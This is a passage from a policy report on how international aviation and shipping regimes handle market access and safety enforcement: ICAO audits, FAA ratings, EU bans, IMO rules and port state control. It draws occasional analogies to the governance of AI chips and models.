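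Winston and Yan (2015), in *Open Skies*, modelled competition between airlines on US international routes. They estimated that open skies agreements were worth at least $4 billion a year to travellers through changes in fares and flight frequency, and that agreements with the remaining countries that had heavy traffic would add about another $4 billion.

The 30% figure is the least certain evidence of cause and effect, because governments may sign liberal agreements where they already expect traffic to grow. Comparing costs before and after an agreement partly addresses this problem. The $4 billion estimate depends on the model and leaves out airlines' gains or losses. Still, the studies use different data and methods, and all find that restrictions on access were expensive. Governments kept these restrictions for decades while the Convention's technical rules were in force, so agreeing on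 technical standards did not by itself loosen them.

### Does bilateral bargaining favour the larger market?

A state with a large market can choose the order in which it negotiates. After its open skies agreement with the Netherlands, the United States signed others with nine smaller European countries in 1995 and with Germany in 1996, and each deal put more pressure on the next country. Passengers from Germany could reach the United States by changing planes in Amsterdam, so German airlines risked losing customers to Dutch ones until Germany signed too.

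The terms also favour a large country. Under the 2007 agreement, American airlines may carry passengers between EU countries as part of a longer international service, but European airlines may not carry passengers between American cities because those flights are domestic. An EU member negotiating alone would have had little chance of changing this, and the EU failed to change it even when its members negotiated together.

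But the larger market has not always won. Ireland had few people and aircraft in 1945, but it still made American airlines stop at Shannon. Britain ended the 1946 agreement against American wishes and got stricter terms, then kept the Heathrow limits for about thirty years. Travellers could use Amsterdam instead of Frankfurt, but business passengers going to London had no good substitute for Heathrow. Bargaining power therefore depended on both the size of the market and whether the other side could get what it wanted elsewhere.

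A general agreement would not necessarily have been fairer. In 1944 the United States, which had most of the transport aircraft, wanted a general exchange of all five freedoms. Under the bilateral system, smaller states could at least refuse or limit individual routes.

The objection is strongest for countries with neither a large market nor a valuable location. Refusing access does little harm to other states, and liberal terms may not help these countries much either. The finding that open skies did not reduce freight costs for poorer countries suggests that permission to compete has little effect where traffic is too thin to attract several airlines.

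### Ownership rules and other restrictions that last

Without the ownership clause, an airline from a third country could have set up a subsidiary in Ireland and used Ireland's rights in the United States, while its own government offered the Americans nothing. A bilateral deal on chips would probably need a similar clause to stop a company in an excluded state from obtaining them through a subsidiary in a favoured one.

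The ownership restriction is hard to remove because it is repeated across many agreements. Suppose an airline flies to 40 countries under 40 agreements, and each country may refuse the airline if foreigners take control of it. A foreign buyer would need to know that all 40 would accept the sale, since the airline could lose an important route if even one refused. No single government can remove the restriction, even if most would like to. FLYING Magazine (2024) says the clause has fragmented the market and hindered cross-border mergers.

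Airlines have found ways around the clause. British Airways and Iberia merged in 2010 under a holding company based in Spain, but Truxal notes that they still operate as separate carriers, with aircraft registered in Britain and Spain. Air France and KLM also combined in 2004. These structures let airlines share ownership while each keeps the national identity on which its traffic rights depend. They are awkward and would be unnecessary if governments dropped the clause.

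Governments can also choose not to enforce the clause, which allows them to refuse an airline but doesn't require them to. Either side can end a bilateral agreement on a year's notice, so the law is quite easy to change, as Britain showed in 1976. Restrictions last mainly because protected airlines lobby to keep them and governments want to trade them away in later negotiations. A version of the Shannon stop survived until the EU-US agreement took effect, long after aircraft no longer needed to refuel there.

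A general treaty could also have preserved bad rules. If the delegates in 1944 had adopted the British plan, changing it might have required the consent of dozens of governments. Under the bilateral system, the United States and the Netherlands could experiment in 1992 without waiting for other governments. But it made the last reforms harder, because the ownership clause continues to have an effect until nearly every partner gives it up.

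### ICAO's work on a new framework

ICAO still works on access, but with much less authority than it has over technical standards. Since 2003 it has offered template air services agreements that states may use or ignore. A panel of experts began a comprehensive review of the templates in 2026, according to the European Civil Aviation Conference's notice *European Coordination Group on economic matters meets for the first time* (2026).

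ICAO promised a "new global economic framework" in a July 2026 article. The British Aviation Group's *Negotiations at ICAO ensure the commercial viability of new technologies and operations* (2026) reproduced part of that article. *Seventh Worldwide Air Transport Conference*, ICAO's official page for a meeting in Montreal from 16 to 20 November, also listed advancing the economic regulatory framework as the first aim.

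The meeting produced a declaration rather than a treaty. ABC Color's *La ONU acuerda reformar el transporte aéreo mundial para impulsar su crecimiento* (2026) reports that representatives of 154 countries approved it and promised to keep opening international markets. Their recommendations now go to ICAO's Council, which may include them in the organisation's policies and plans. IATA welcomed the results but warned that the main challenge would be turning the promises into concrete measures.

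## How aviation safety rules are enforced without a treaty on routes

The Chicago Convention gave ICAO the job of writing safety standards but almost no power to punish a state that ignores them. ICAO audits governments, publishes their scores and warns other members about serious failures. Individual governments impose the heaviest penalty, which is to stop or limit another country's flights. They can do this because the Convention left each state in control of its own airspace.

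### How a standard takes effect

Under Article 37 of the Convention, states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO can adopt standards and recommended practices. ICAO considers *standards* necessary for safety or regularity and *recommended practices* only desirable. ICAO publishes both in annexes to the Convention, which now number 19 and cover subjects from pilot licences to accident investigation.

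A new standard goes through four steps:

1. Expert panels draft the text, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews it, and governments comment.
2. The Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states, votes on it. Article 90 requires a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes.
3. ICAO sends the text to all its members. It takes effect after three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. That would now take 97 of the 193 members.
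4. Each state brings its own rules into line or tells ICAO how they differ.

ICAO's members have never assembled a majority against a standard. Because silence counts as consent, ICAO can update its technical rules without waiting for national parliaments to approve them. An amendment to the Convention itself binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take decades.

### How far the standards bind

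ICAO standards are only partly binding, although lawyers and officials often describe them as binding. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days when the Council amends an existing standard, and ICAO then informs the other members. A state that files a difference complies with the Convention even if its rules fall below the standard. The rules of the air are stricter over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules and allows no national differences.

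Filing a difference can also limit where a state's pilots and aircraft can fly. Under Article 33, states must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, but only if the requirements behind them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. A government that tests its pilots' health less often than the standard requires can file a difference and keep issuing licences, and those pilots can fly at home. But other states no longer have to accept the licences, so an airline that employs these pilots may lose its foreign routes.

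Without Article 33, an airline flying to 30 countries might need 30 airworthiness certificates for each aircraft. Recognition avoids this, but a government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on inspectors it does not supervise. For almost fifty years after the Chicago conference, nobody checked systematically whether those inspectors did their work.

### ICAO's audits

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then began to examine how other governments supervised their airlines that flew to the United States, and set up a formal rating programme in 1992. ICAO followed with voluntary assessments and in 1999 launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which covers all members. A Council paper from ICAO (2025) attributes the audit programme to rising accident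 numbers in the late 1980s and 1990s. The American ratings probably also contributed to its creation, since many governments would rather answer to an organisation they belong to than to the FAA.

ICAO's *oversight audits* check whether a state supervises its own aviation industry, and don't inspect airlines directly. Auditors ask a standard set of questions covering eight areas, such as aircraft operations, air traffic services and accident investigation, and eight "critical elements" of supervision. Five elements concern what the state has set up, including laws, a regulator, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern the regulator's work in issuing licences and certificates, checking the holders on an ongoing basis, and making sure the problems it finds are fixed.

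The score, called *effective implementation*, is the share of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily, as ICAO explains in its guide to the programme. Every question has the same weight, so a state with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%.

The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to a July 2026 release from ICAO. The weakest elements were resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and continuing surveillance. The Council paper gives figures for the end of 2024, when the average was 67.71%:

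| | Average score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 67.71% |
| **Weakest critical elements** | |
| Resolving safety issues | 57.14% |
| Surveillance | 63.07% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63.21% |
| **Weakest audit areas** | |
| Accident investigation | 56.05% |
| Aerodromes | 66.38% |

States are therefore better at writing safety rules than at following up on violations. ICAO had audited 187 states by then, and 54 of them scored below 60%. Among the audits from 2022 to 2024, 25 raised a state's score, by an average of 11 points, and 17 lowered it, by an average of 17 points.

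Some scores are old. ICAO carried out 36 full audits in those three years, and at that pace it would need more than 15 years to audit all 187 states again. Between audits, it relies on follow-up missions and documents. Governments also ask for delays, and ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports seven postponements and 20 completed activities in 2025. In the same issue, the official in charge of the programme sees a need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has made no decision.

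ICAO does not penalise states for low scores. Its strongest warning is a *significant safety concern*, which it issues when a state lets someone use a licence or approval even though the minimum requirements are not met, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The state's regulator receives the technical details and must report its progress. ICAO also sends the findings to all other members so that they can take whatever action they think necessary. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained open, one of them from 2018, in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new concern that year.

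### Nigeria, 2023 to 2026

Nigeria scored 70.12% in an ICAO audit in August and September 2023. When an ICAO team returned in April 2026, the score rose to 91.45%, according to a statement from Nigeria's regulator, *Nigeria Records 91.4% in Aviation Safety Rating as ICAO Concludes ICVM Audit* (NCAA, 2026). The result was still subject to ICAO review, and by November Nigerian officials were reporting it as 91.30%.

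Much of the work between the two visits was administrative. Sumaina (2026) reports in *Aviation Safety Oversight* that more than 100 inspectors took courses in Italy and Dubai, and that others trained on the job under an arrangement with Rwanda. The regulator also bought software for licensing and for pilots' medical records, and changed its procedures so that new ICAO standards would enter national law on time. Aerodromes improved most. Their score rose from about 57.6% to 95.16%, and all five designated international airports now have certificates, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *NCAA fortifies aerodrome certification oversight, trains inspectors*.

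The 2026 visit was a validation mission, although the Nigerian press often called it a new audit. The team checked whether Nigeria had corrected the faults that auditors found in 2023. It could not confirm that everything satisfactory in 2023 was still satisfactory.

ICAO also raised a significant safety concern after this mission. Nigeria had resolved it by November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026). A state can evidently pass nine out of ten audit questions and still have a gap that ICAO considers immediately dangerous. The average doesn't reveal such gaps because a missing form counts as much as a missing inspection. Festus Keyamo, the aviation minister, now wants a score of 99%, according to *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA* (Omobola, 2026). However, the last few points may matter less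 than which questions Nigeria still fails.

Nigeria made these changes even though the EU had not banned its airlines as a group. Keyamo did mention foreign markets, saying in The Whistler's *ICAO Audit* that the 2023 score was very low and affected how Nigerian airlines rated internationally. *NCAA Issues Aerodrome Certificates to Kano, Port Harcourt International Airports* (Sumaina, 2025) reports that the head of the regulator, when he issued two of the airport certificates, said certification also often lowers insurance premiums. Both men were praising their own work, but their reasons are plausible.

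### Ratings, bans and safety clauses

The FAA's programme rates each country it assesses as Category 1 if the national regulator meets ICAO's minimum standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they may not add new ones with their own aircraft. American airlines may not sell seats under their own flight codes on those airlines' flights. Because the rating applies to the regulator, the restrictions apply to every airline from that country, including well-run ones.

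The European Union can ban airlines completely. Its members agreed on a common list in 2005, after accidents involving foreign charter airlines killed many European travellers, and published the first one in March 2006. The European Commission decides on entries after consulting experts from the member states, and it may ban one airline, certain aircraft or every airline that a country certifies. In June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines: 142 from 17 states with poor supervision, 22 from Russia, and five banned for their own failings.

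Most modern bilateral air services agreements also contain a safety clause. In the standard US open skies text, each government recognises the other's certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, much as the 1945 agreement with Ireland did. Either government may ask for talks about the other's safety standards. If it then finds that they fall below ICAO's minimum, it notifies the other government, which has a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the problem remains, the government that gave notice may suspend or limit the other country's airlines. The clause gives a government a legal way to restrict flights without ending the agreement.

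| Measure | Who decides | Target | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight audit | ICAO | National regulator | Public score and a plan to correct faults |
| Significant safety concern | ICAO | National regulator | Warning to all members |
| Category 2 rating | FAA | National regulator | No new flights to the US |
| Air safety list | European Commission | One airline or all of a state's airlines | Ban or limits on flights to the EU |
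| Safety clause | Either government in a bilateral deal | The partner's airlines | Suspension or limits after talks |

### The downgrade of Mexico

The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. On 25 May 2021, the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2.

Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not open new routes. The timing hurt them because travel between the two countries was recovering quickly from the pandemic. Airlines such as Volaris and Viva Aerobus had to use new aircraft elsewhere, while their American competitors could still add flights to Mexico. The downgrade also reduced business for Delta, an American airline, which had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico.

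The Mexican government changed its aviation law and strengthened the regulator, with technical help from the FAA. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

The airlines bore most of the cost of a government agency's faults. They could not fix these faults themselves, but they had strong reason to press the government to do so, which is probably how a downgrade produces results. The effect does not always last. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating four months later, so the 2021 downgrade was the second in eleven years.

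### Does enforcement depend on access?

The delegates at Chicago wrote the safety standards separately from commercial rights, but the strongest sanction for breaking the standards is the loss of those rights. This is an example of what we earlier called enforcement linkage. A state may lose routes if it fails on safety, but it doesn't gain the right to fly anywhere by meeting every standard.

An ICAO finding can lead to lost business for a country's airlines, as it did in Thailand. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its regulator certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea were refusing new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published its significant safety concern in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and made airlines recertify. ICAO closed the concern in October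 2017.

Nigeria is a partial counterexample, because an audit score and a follow-up visit were enough to prompt large changes. States also have their own reasons to follow the standards, since pilots and controllers need shared signals and procedures. The threat of losing access matters more for duties that are costly and hard for outsiders to see, such as paying enough inspectors. States also score worst on these duties.

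The threat is weak against an airline that flies only at home. It also fails against a state that has already lost its access for other reasons, as Russia had in 2022. Russian airlines were then operating about 500 foreign-leased aircraft, many registered in Bermuda or Ireland. After the invasion of Ukraine, EU sanctions required European lessors to end their contracts by 28 March. Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of Bermuda-registered aircraft in Russia on 12 March because it could no longer be confident that they were safe.

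Two days later Russia adopted a law that let its airlines put the leased aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. Article 18 of the Chicago Convention forbids valid registration in more than one state, and the owners had not agreed to any transfer. In April the EU added Russian airlines to its safety list and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating. ICAO issued a significant safety concern in June.

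None of this made Russia reverse the policy. The EU and the United States had closed their airspace to Russian airlines within a week of the invasion, so the safety measures barred those airlines from routes they had already lost. Russia needed the aircraft for its domestic network, and returning them would have done it more harm than any penalty still available. ICAO's members voted Russia off the Council in October 2022, but at the end of 2024 Russia still had an open safety concern.

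Withdrawing access therefore works as a sanction only if the target country still has some access to lose. If a supplier had already cut off a country's advanced chips for strategic reasons, it could hardly enforce AI safety rules by threatening to withhold the same chips.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual acceptance can also fail when the certificate comes from a regulator that others trust. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor.

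The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its work. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The EU and many other governments followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis to ground it. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after Canada did.

Article 33 was little help in this dispute because it deals with certificates for individual aircraft and crews. Regulators accept each other's approval of a new design mainly under bilateral safety agreements, such as the one between the EU and the United States that took effect in 2011. These agreements avoid duplicate testing, but they do not oblige a government to keep an aircraft flying when it doubts that the aircraft is safe.

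The return to service was just as uneven. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft on 18 November 2020. Canada and the EU carried out their own reviews and cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. European regulators have since examined new Boeing designs more closely instead of relying on the FAA's findings.

The grounding followed a failure of certification, but in some ways separate national control worked well. If the Convention had required every state to accept the American certificate until ICAO decided otherwise, the aircraft might have flown for longer. The drawback is that states applying a common standard can quickly stop reaching the same decisions. ICAO had no authority to settle the disagreement, and its audits were not designed to find a fault in one aircraft's software.

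### Do audits and ratings prevent accidents?

Flying has become much safer since ICAO began its audits. The Council paper compares the number of fatal accidents each year with an estimate of how many there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. Actual accidents fell steadily while the estimate rose. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audits, because they were only one of several initiatives that ICAO credits for the result. Over the same period, aircraft also improved, and systems that warn pilots about approaching terrain became standard.

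IATA runs a separate audit programme for individual airlines. In 2025, airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to figures reproduced by intravelreport (2026), a travel blog. The difference is large, but well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit. The figures also concern audits of companies, so they provide little evidence about audits of governments.

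Fatal accidents are now too rare to be a good measure of any one country's progress. ICAO's July 2026 release counts four in 2025 among 38 million scheduled flights by larger aircraft, or 0.11 per million. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would have one fatal accident about every 90 years. If its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would still have only one about every nine years. The changes that raised Nigeria's score may well have made flying there safer, but accident statistics will not confirm this any time soon.

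A better study would use more frequent events, such as faults that inspectors find on parked aircraft, and compare downgraded countries, before and after the downgrade, with similar countries that kept their rating. Without that kind of evidence, the case that outside pressure improves supervision is stronger than the case that it prevents crashes. According to ICAO, average scores across the audit areas rose by 7.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, though some of that rise may reflect governments learning how to answer the questions.

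### Are the ratings disguised protection?

Governments subject to a downgrade or ban often suspect that it is meant to protect competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because the authorities that judge foreign regulators belong to governments with airlines of their own. During Mexico's downgrade, American carriers could expand there for more than two years while Mexican carriers could not add routes in response. In June 2025, 12 of the 17 countries whose airlines the EU had banned for poor supervision were African, and European airlines carry much of the traffic between Africa and Europe.

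The FAA adds to the suspicion by publishing a country's category without the detailed findings behind it. The EU explains each decision in its regulations and lets airlines and regulators present their case before the Commission acts.

However, protectionism does not explain these decisions well. The FAA has downgraded close US partners, including South Korea in 2001 and Israel in 2008. Thailand stayed in Category 2 until April 2025, although for most of that time no Thai airline flew to the United States. Many of the airlines on the EU list are small and have never served Europe, so banning them does little for European companies.

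ICAO's findings offer an independent check because its auditors work for an organisation to which both sides belong. Six states had open safety concerns at the end of 2024. In June 2025 the EU banned all airlines from two of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, along with 22 airlines from Russia and one from Zimbabwe. It banned none from the other two, Bhutan and Ecuador. Some mismatch between findings and bans is expected, because a concern about an airport or air traffic control does not necessarily justify banning an airline.

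Nepal has a better complaint about the EU, which banned all its airlines in December 2013. ICAO closed its significant safety concern there in 2017 and gave the country a score of about 70% in 2022, nearly the same as Nigeria received a year later. Nigeria's airlines could still fly to Europe, while Nepal's remained banned in June 2025. The Commission had grounds for caution, since Nepal has had several fatal crashes and its aviation authority both regulates airports and runs them. But a government that has resolved ICAO's most urgent concern can still spend years trying to satisfy the Commission, and ICAO cannot lift the ban.

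## Shipping: safety rules, cargo shares and inspection in port

In shipping, governments took the opposite approach when delegates from 32 states met in Geneva in February and March 1948 and included commercial subjects in the charter of a new technical agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The charter took ten years to enter into force. The delay harmed ship safety less than its length suggests, because governments kept the safety rules in separate treaties that any state with a port could help enforce.

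### The economic clauses of 1948

The first UN proposal was for a purely technical body, according to *The Curriculum of Imco* (Padwa, 1960), a history of the agency's early years. But the United Nations Treaty Series records that when the UN's Economic and Social Council called the Geneva conference in March 1947, it asked delegates to consider whether the body should also deal with "unfair restrictive practices by shipping concerns".

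The delegates agreed to the wider role. Article 1 of the *Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1948), which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints, gave the agency three main tasks:

- helping governments cooperate on technical matters and encouraging high standards of safety
- encouraging governments to remove discrimination and unnecessary restrictions against foreign shipping
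- considering unfair restrictive practices by shipping companies.

The second and third tasks belong to the access layer, though the convention gave the agency little power over them. Article 2 limited the agency to advice. Article 4 required it to leave a matter to the normal processes of the shipping business if these could settle it. It could take up a complaint about companies only if those processes had failed, the governments concerned had already negotiated directly, and one of those governments asked it to.

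These limits did not satisfy the shipowning states. Twenty-one delegations voted for the convention, China voted against it, and seven abstained, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden. In December 1954 Norway's ambassador told the US government that all three Scandinavian states still opposed the agency. Greece ratified the convention in 1950, withdrew its ratification in 1956 and restored it in 1958. It warned that it might leave if the agency took up matters of a "commercial and economic nature". The Scandinavian states joined in 1958 and 1959 with similar warnings.

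India, by contrast, wanted to build up a national fleet with cheap loans and reserved cargoes, and worried that the clause on discrimination might be used against such support. When it joined, it therefore declared that its support for national shipping was consistent with the convention.

### How much of the delay the clauses explain

The 1948 convention that created the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization, could enter into force only once 21 states had joined, including seven with fleets of at least a million gross tons each. It entered into force on 17 March 1958, ten years after it was adopted. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation had taken less than 28 months.

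The economic clauses explain why four important shipowning states stayed out or hesitated, but they explain less about the others. The 21 states that voted for the convention were enough to bring it into force, and they probably had enough large fleets to pass the tonnage test, but many simply took years to ratify.

Padwa's sources also record that Chile called the agency's structure undemocratic in 1951, and that some critics feared governments would take over decisions that had belonged to the industry. There was also little urgency, because ships had updated safety rules more than five years before the agency existed. A separate conference in London revised the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, later in 1948, and the new version took effect in 1952 with the British government looking after it.

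The most important documented objection to the convention was to these clauses, which probably lengthened the delay in its entry into force by several years. There is no good evidence that it would have entered into force quickly without them.

The agency held its first session in January 1959 and concentrated on technical work, as Lagoni notes in *International Maritime Organization (IMO)*. Its charter still contains the economic clauses, but they have hardly been used. Commercial rivalry still affected the technical work. According to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, eight of the 14 seats on the Maritime Safety Committee were for the largest shipowning nations. The first assembly did not elect Liberia or Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. In 1960 the International Court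 of Justice advised that the election had violated the convention.

### Cargo shares and the liner code

The dispute over access moved to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Many owners of liners (ships that sail fixed routes on a schedule) belonged to *liner conferences*, cartels that set freight rates and shared out sailings. Developing countries complained that the conferences charged them too much and kept their new national shipping lines out.

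Seventy-nine states took part in both sessions of the UNCTAD conference that produced the *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences* (1974). Britain, the United States and the Scandinavian states voted against the code.

The code is known for dividing cargo 40-40-20. Its text gives the shipping lines of the two trading countries equal rights and suggests about 20% for lines from elsewhere, which leaves 40% for each country's lines. If a conference carried 500,000 tonnes a year between Ghana and West Germany, Ghanaian lines could claim 200,000 tonnes. But the shares covered only cargo that the conference carried. If independent lines from other countries carried another 300,000 tonnes, those 200,000 tonnes would be 25% of the whole liner trade.

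The code could enter into force only after 24 states, together holding at least 25% of world tonnage in general cargo and container ships, had joined, according to the article reproduced in i-law, a legal database. There were enough developing countries to meet the first requirement, but they didn't have the tonnage to meet the second. The code took effect only on 6 October 1983, after West Germany and the Netherlands had joined. The European Community had let its members ratify on condition that they did not apply the cargo shares among themselves, or with other rich countries that agreed to do the same. The states whose fleets brought the code into force had therefore exempted much of their own trade from the cargo shares.

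Parties also struggled to apply the code. UNCTAD issued its *Guidelines towards the application of the Convention on a Code of Conduct* (1986) because developing countries had asked for help interpreting the rules. Meanwhile, independent container lines took business from the conferences, and the United States never joined the code.

In 2006 the EU decided to end the exemption from competition law that had allowed liner conferences to operate. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1490/2007* (2007) acknowledged that member states could then no longer meet their obligations under the code. The ban took effect on 18 October 2008. Bulgaria gave notice of withdrawal that December, and Belgium followed in 2019, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences*.

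The lack of agreed access rules had a different effect in shipping than in aviation, because an airline needs a government's permission for each international route, while merchant ships can usually trade between any two countries whose ports are open. Some states made bilateral deals to reserve cargo, but the failure of the code mostly left the market to whichever shipping lines could compete. This did little to help countries that wanted their own fleets.

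### Tacit acceptance

SOLAS covers subjects such as construction, fire protection, lifeboats, radio and safety management. Governments wrote the first version in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank, and the current one in 1974.

Under the 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, and governments were usually slow to do so. IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force.

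The 1974 text reversed the presumption for most technical rules. The procedure, called *tacit acceptance*, has three steps:

1. A two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting adopts the amendment, usually in the Maritime Safety Committee.
2. Governments have a fixed period, normally two years and never less than one, in which to object.
3. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. It takes effect six months later.

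With about 170 parties, at least 57 would have to object. The tonnage test gives large shipping registers extra weight, which ICAO's similar procedure does not give to large aviation powers. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, but its ships may still have to follow it abroad.

### No more favourable treatment

The *flag state*, the country where an owner registers a ship, has the main duty to inspect it and issue its safety certificates. Owners can choose almost any flag, and registers earn fees from the ships they attract. This gives registers some reason to be lenient. It would also give states a reason to stay out of the safety treaties if doing so spared their ships the cost of complying.

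A 1978 protocol to SOLAS removed most of that advantage. Parties must apply the rules to ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships are not treated more favourably than parties' ships. Suppose a state refuses to join SOLAS and lets its ships sail with half the required lifeboats. Those ships could still trade between non-parties, but an inspector in Rotterdam would treat the missing lifeboats as a fault, just as on a Dutch ship.

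The rule works because a port is part of a state's territory, and the state can set conditions for entry. It also partly addresses the free-rider problem in agreements on public goods, because the non-party doesn't have to consent and the other parties don't have to offer it anything to join. For AI, an equivalent rule would require foreign models to meet the same safety rules as domestic ones before their developers could sell access to them. It would not cover a model that its developer used only at home.

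### Port state control, step by step

Under *port state control*, a state inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them. European governments organised it jointly after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978. Their Paris Memorandum of 1982 is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, and now covers most European coastal states and Canada. Eight other regions have similar agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

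Port inspectors select ships using a shared database, which gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, operating company, certifying organisation and inspection record. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five to six months, standard-risk ships every 10 to 12, and low-risk ships every 24 to 36. An accident or a crew complaint can lead to an earlier inspection.

The flag's record depends on detentions over three years. The Paris authorities treat 7% as the acceptable rate and allow a margin for chance. For *N* inspections, the two limits are

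0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)).

For a flag with 100 inspections, the limits are about 2.3 and 11.7 detentions, so a flag with two or fewer is on the white list, one with 12 or more is on the black list, and the rest are grey. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been on the white list, so a register that welcomes foreign owners is not necessarily lax.

Port inspectors first check the certificates, the crew's qualifications and the general condition of the ship. If they find clear grounds for concern, they test equipment and may ask the crew to run a fire or lifeboat drill. High-risk ships get a fuller inspection from the start.

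**Detention.** Officers can give the owner a deadline to fix minor faults. If a fault makes the ship clearly dangerous to its crew or the environment, they hold it in port until it is repaired, or let it sail only to an agreed repair yard, at the owner's expense. The owner of a ship that earns $15,000 a day would lose $150,000 in ten days of detention, plus the cost of repairs. The owner can appeal and claim compensation if the authorities detained the ship unduly.

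Under the system introduced in 2011, a ship with a black-list flag faces a ban from every port in the region after a third detention within 36 months. For grey-list flags, the period is 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least 12 and the third at least 24, and a further detention can lead to a permanent ban. Ships that leave port in breach of a detention order also face a ban.

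The Paris authorities carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year. About 4% of these ended in detention each year from 2022 to 2024, up from about 3% in 2019. The rise does not prove that ships became more dangerous, since inspectors choose ships by risk and may have become stricter.

### Does inspection prevent accidents?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) followed ships through Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001. The number of faults fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Part of that fall may be chance, because a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to do better next time even if its owner changes nothing.

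Knapp and Franses (2007) studied accidents directly, using about 183,000 inspections and 11,700 casualties. They estimated that an inspection reduced the probability of a very serious casualty by around 5%. Inspectors pick the riskier ships, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected ships would make inspection look useless or even harmful. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for risk, but it is still more direct evidence than anything available for ICAO's audits.

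Inspection in port has the same weakness as aviation bans. It cannot reach ships that stay away. An owner can move a banned ship to a region with weaker inspections. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil avoid European ports, and some sail under false flags.

### The net-zero framework

IMO members agreed in 2023 to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050. Their main plan, the net-zero framework, combines a technical rule on fuel with a system of payments.

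*Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes how the scheme would work. Large ships, which produce 85% of the industry's emissions, would have to meet two fuel standards that become stricter every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fixed fee on the shortfall into a fund run by the IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. Ships that beat both could sell credits to the worst performers. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

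The draft set the fees at $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for a shortfall between the two standards and $380 per tonne for any shortfall beyond the lower one. A ship with 1,000 tonnes of the first and 500 tonnes of the second would owe $100,000 plus $190,000, or $290,000.

Sixty-three delegations backed the framework in April 2025, after American diplomats had walked out and threatened "reciprocal measures" against its supporters. In October IMO met to adopt it as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Once adopted, the amendment would have been subject to tacit acceptance, so states that disliked the payments would have had little chance of stopping them. The United States proposed to require explicit acceptance instead, and threatened supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees. Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

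### The framework in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to end work on the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The spring meeting continued work on the framework and created a working group to seek a compromise. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that nearly 100 delegations spoke. The September talks also left the text largely intact, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*.

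By November the United States had outlined a deal it could accept. Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), which relies on informal reports from the talks, says that Washington wanted a single fuel target and no IMO fund or carbon tax, and that its delegation reportedly told the others IMO was "not the World Bank".

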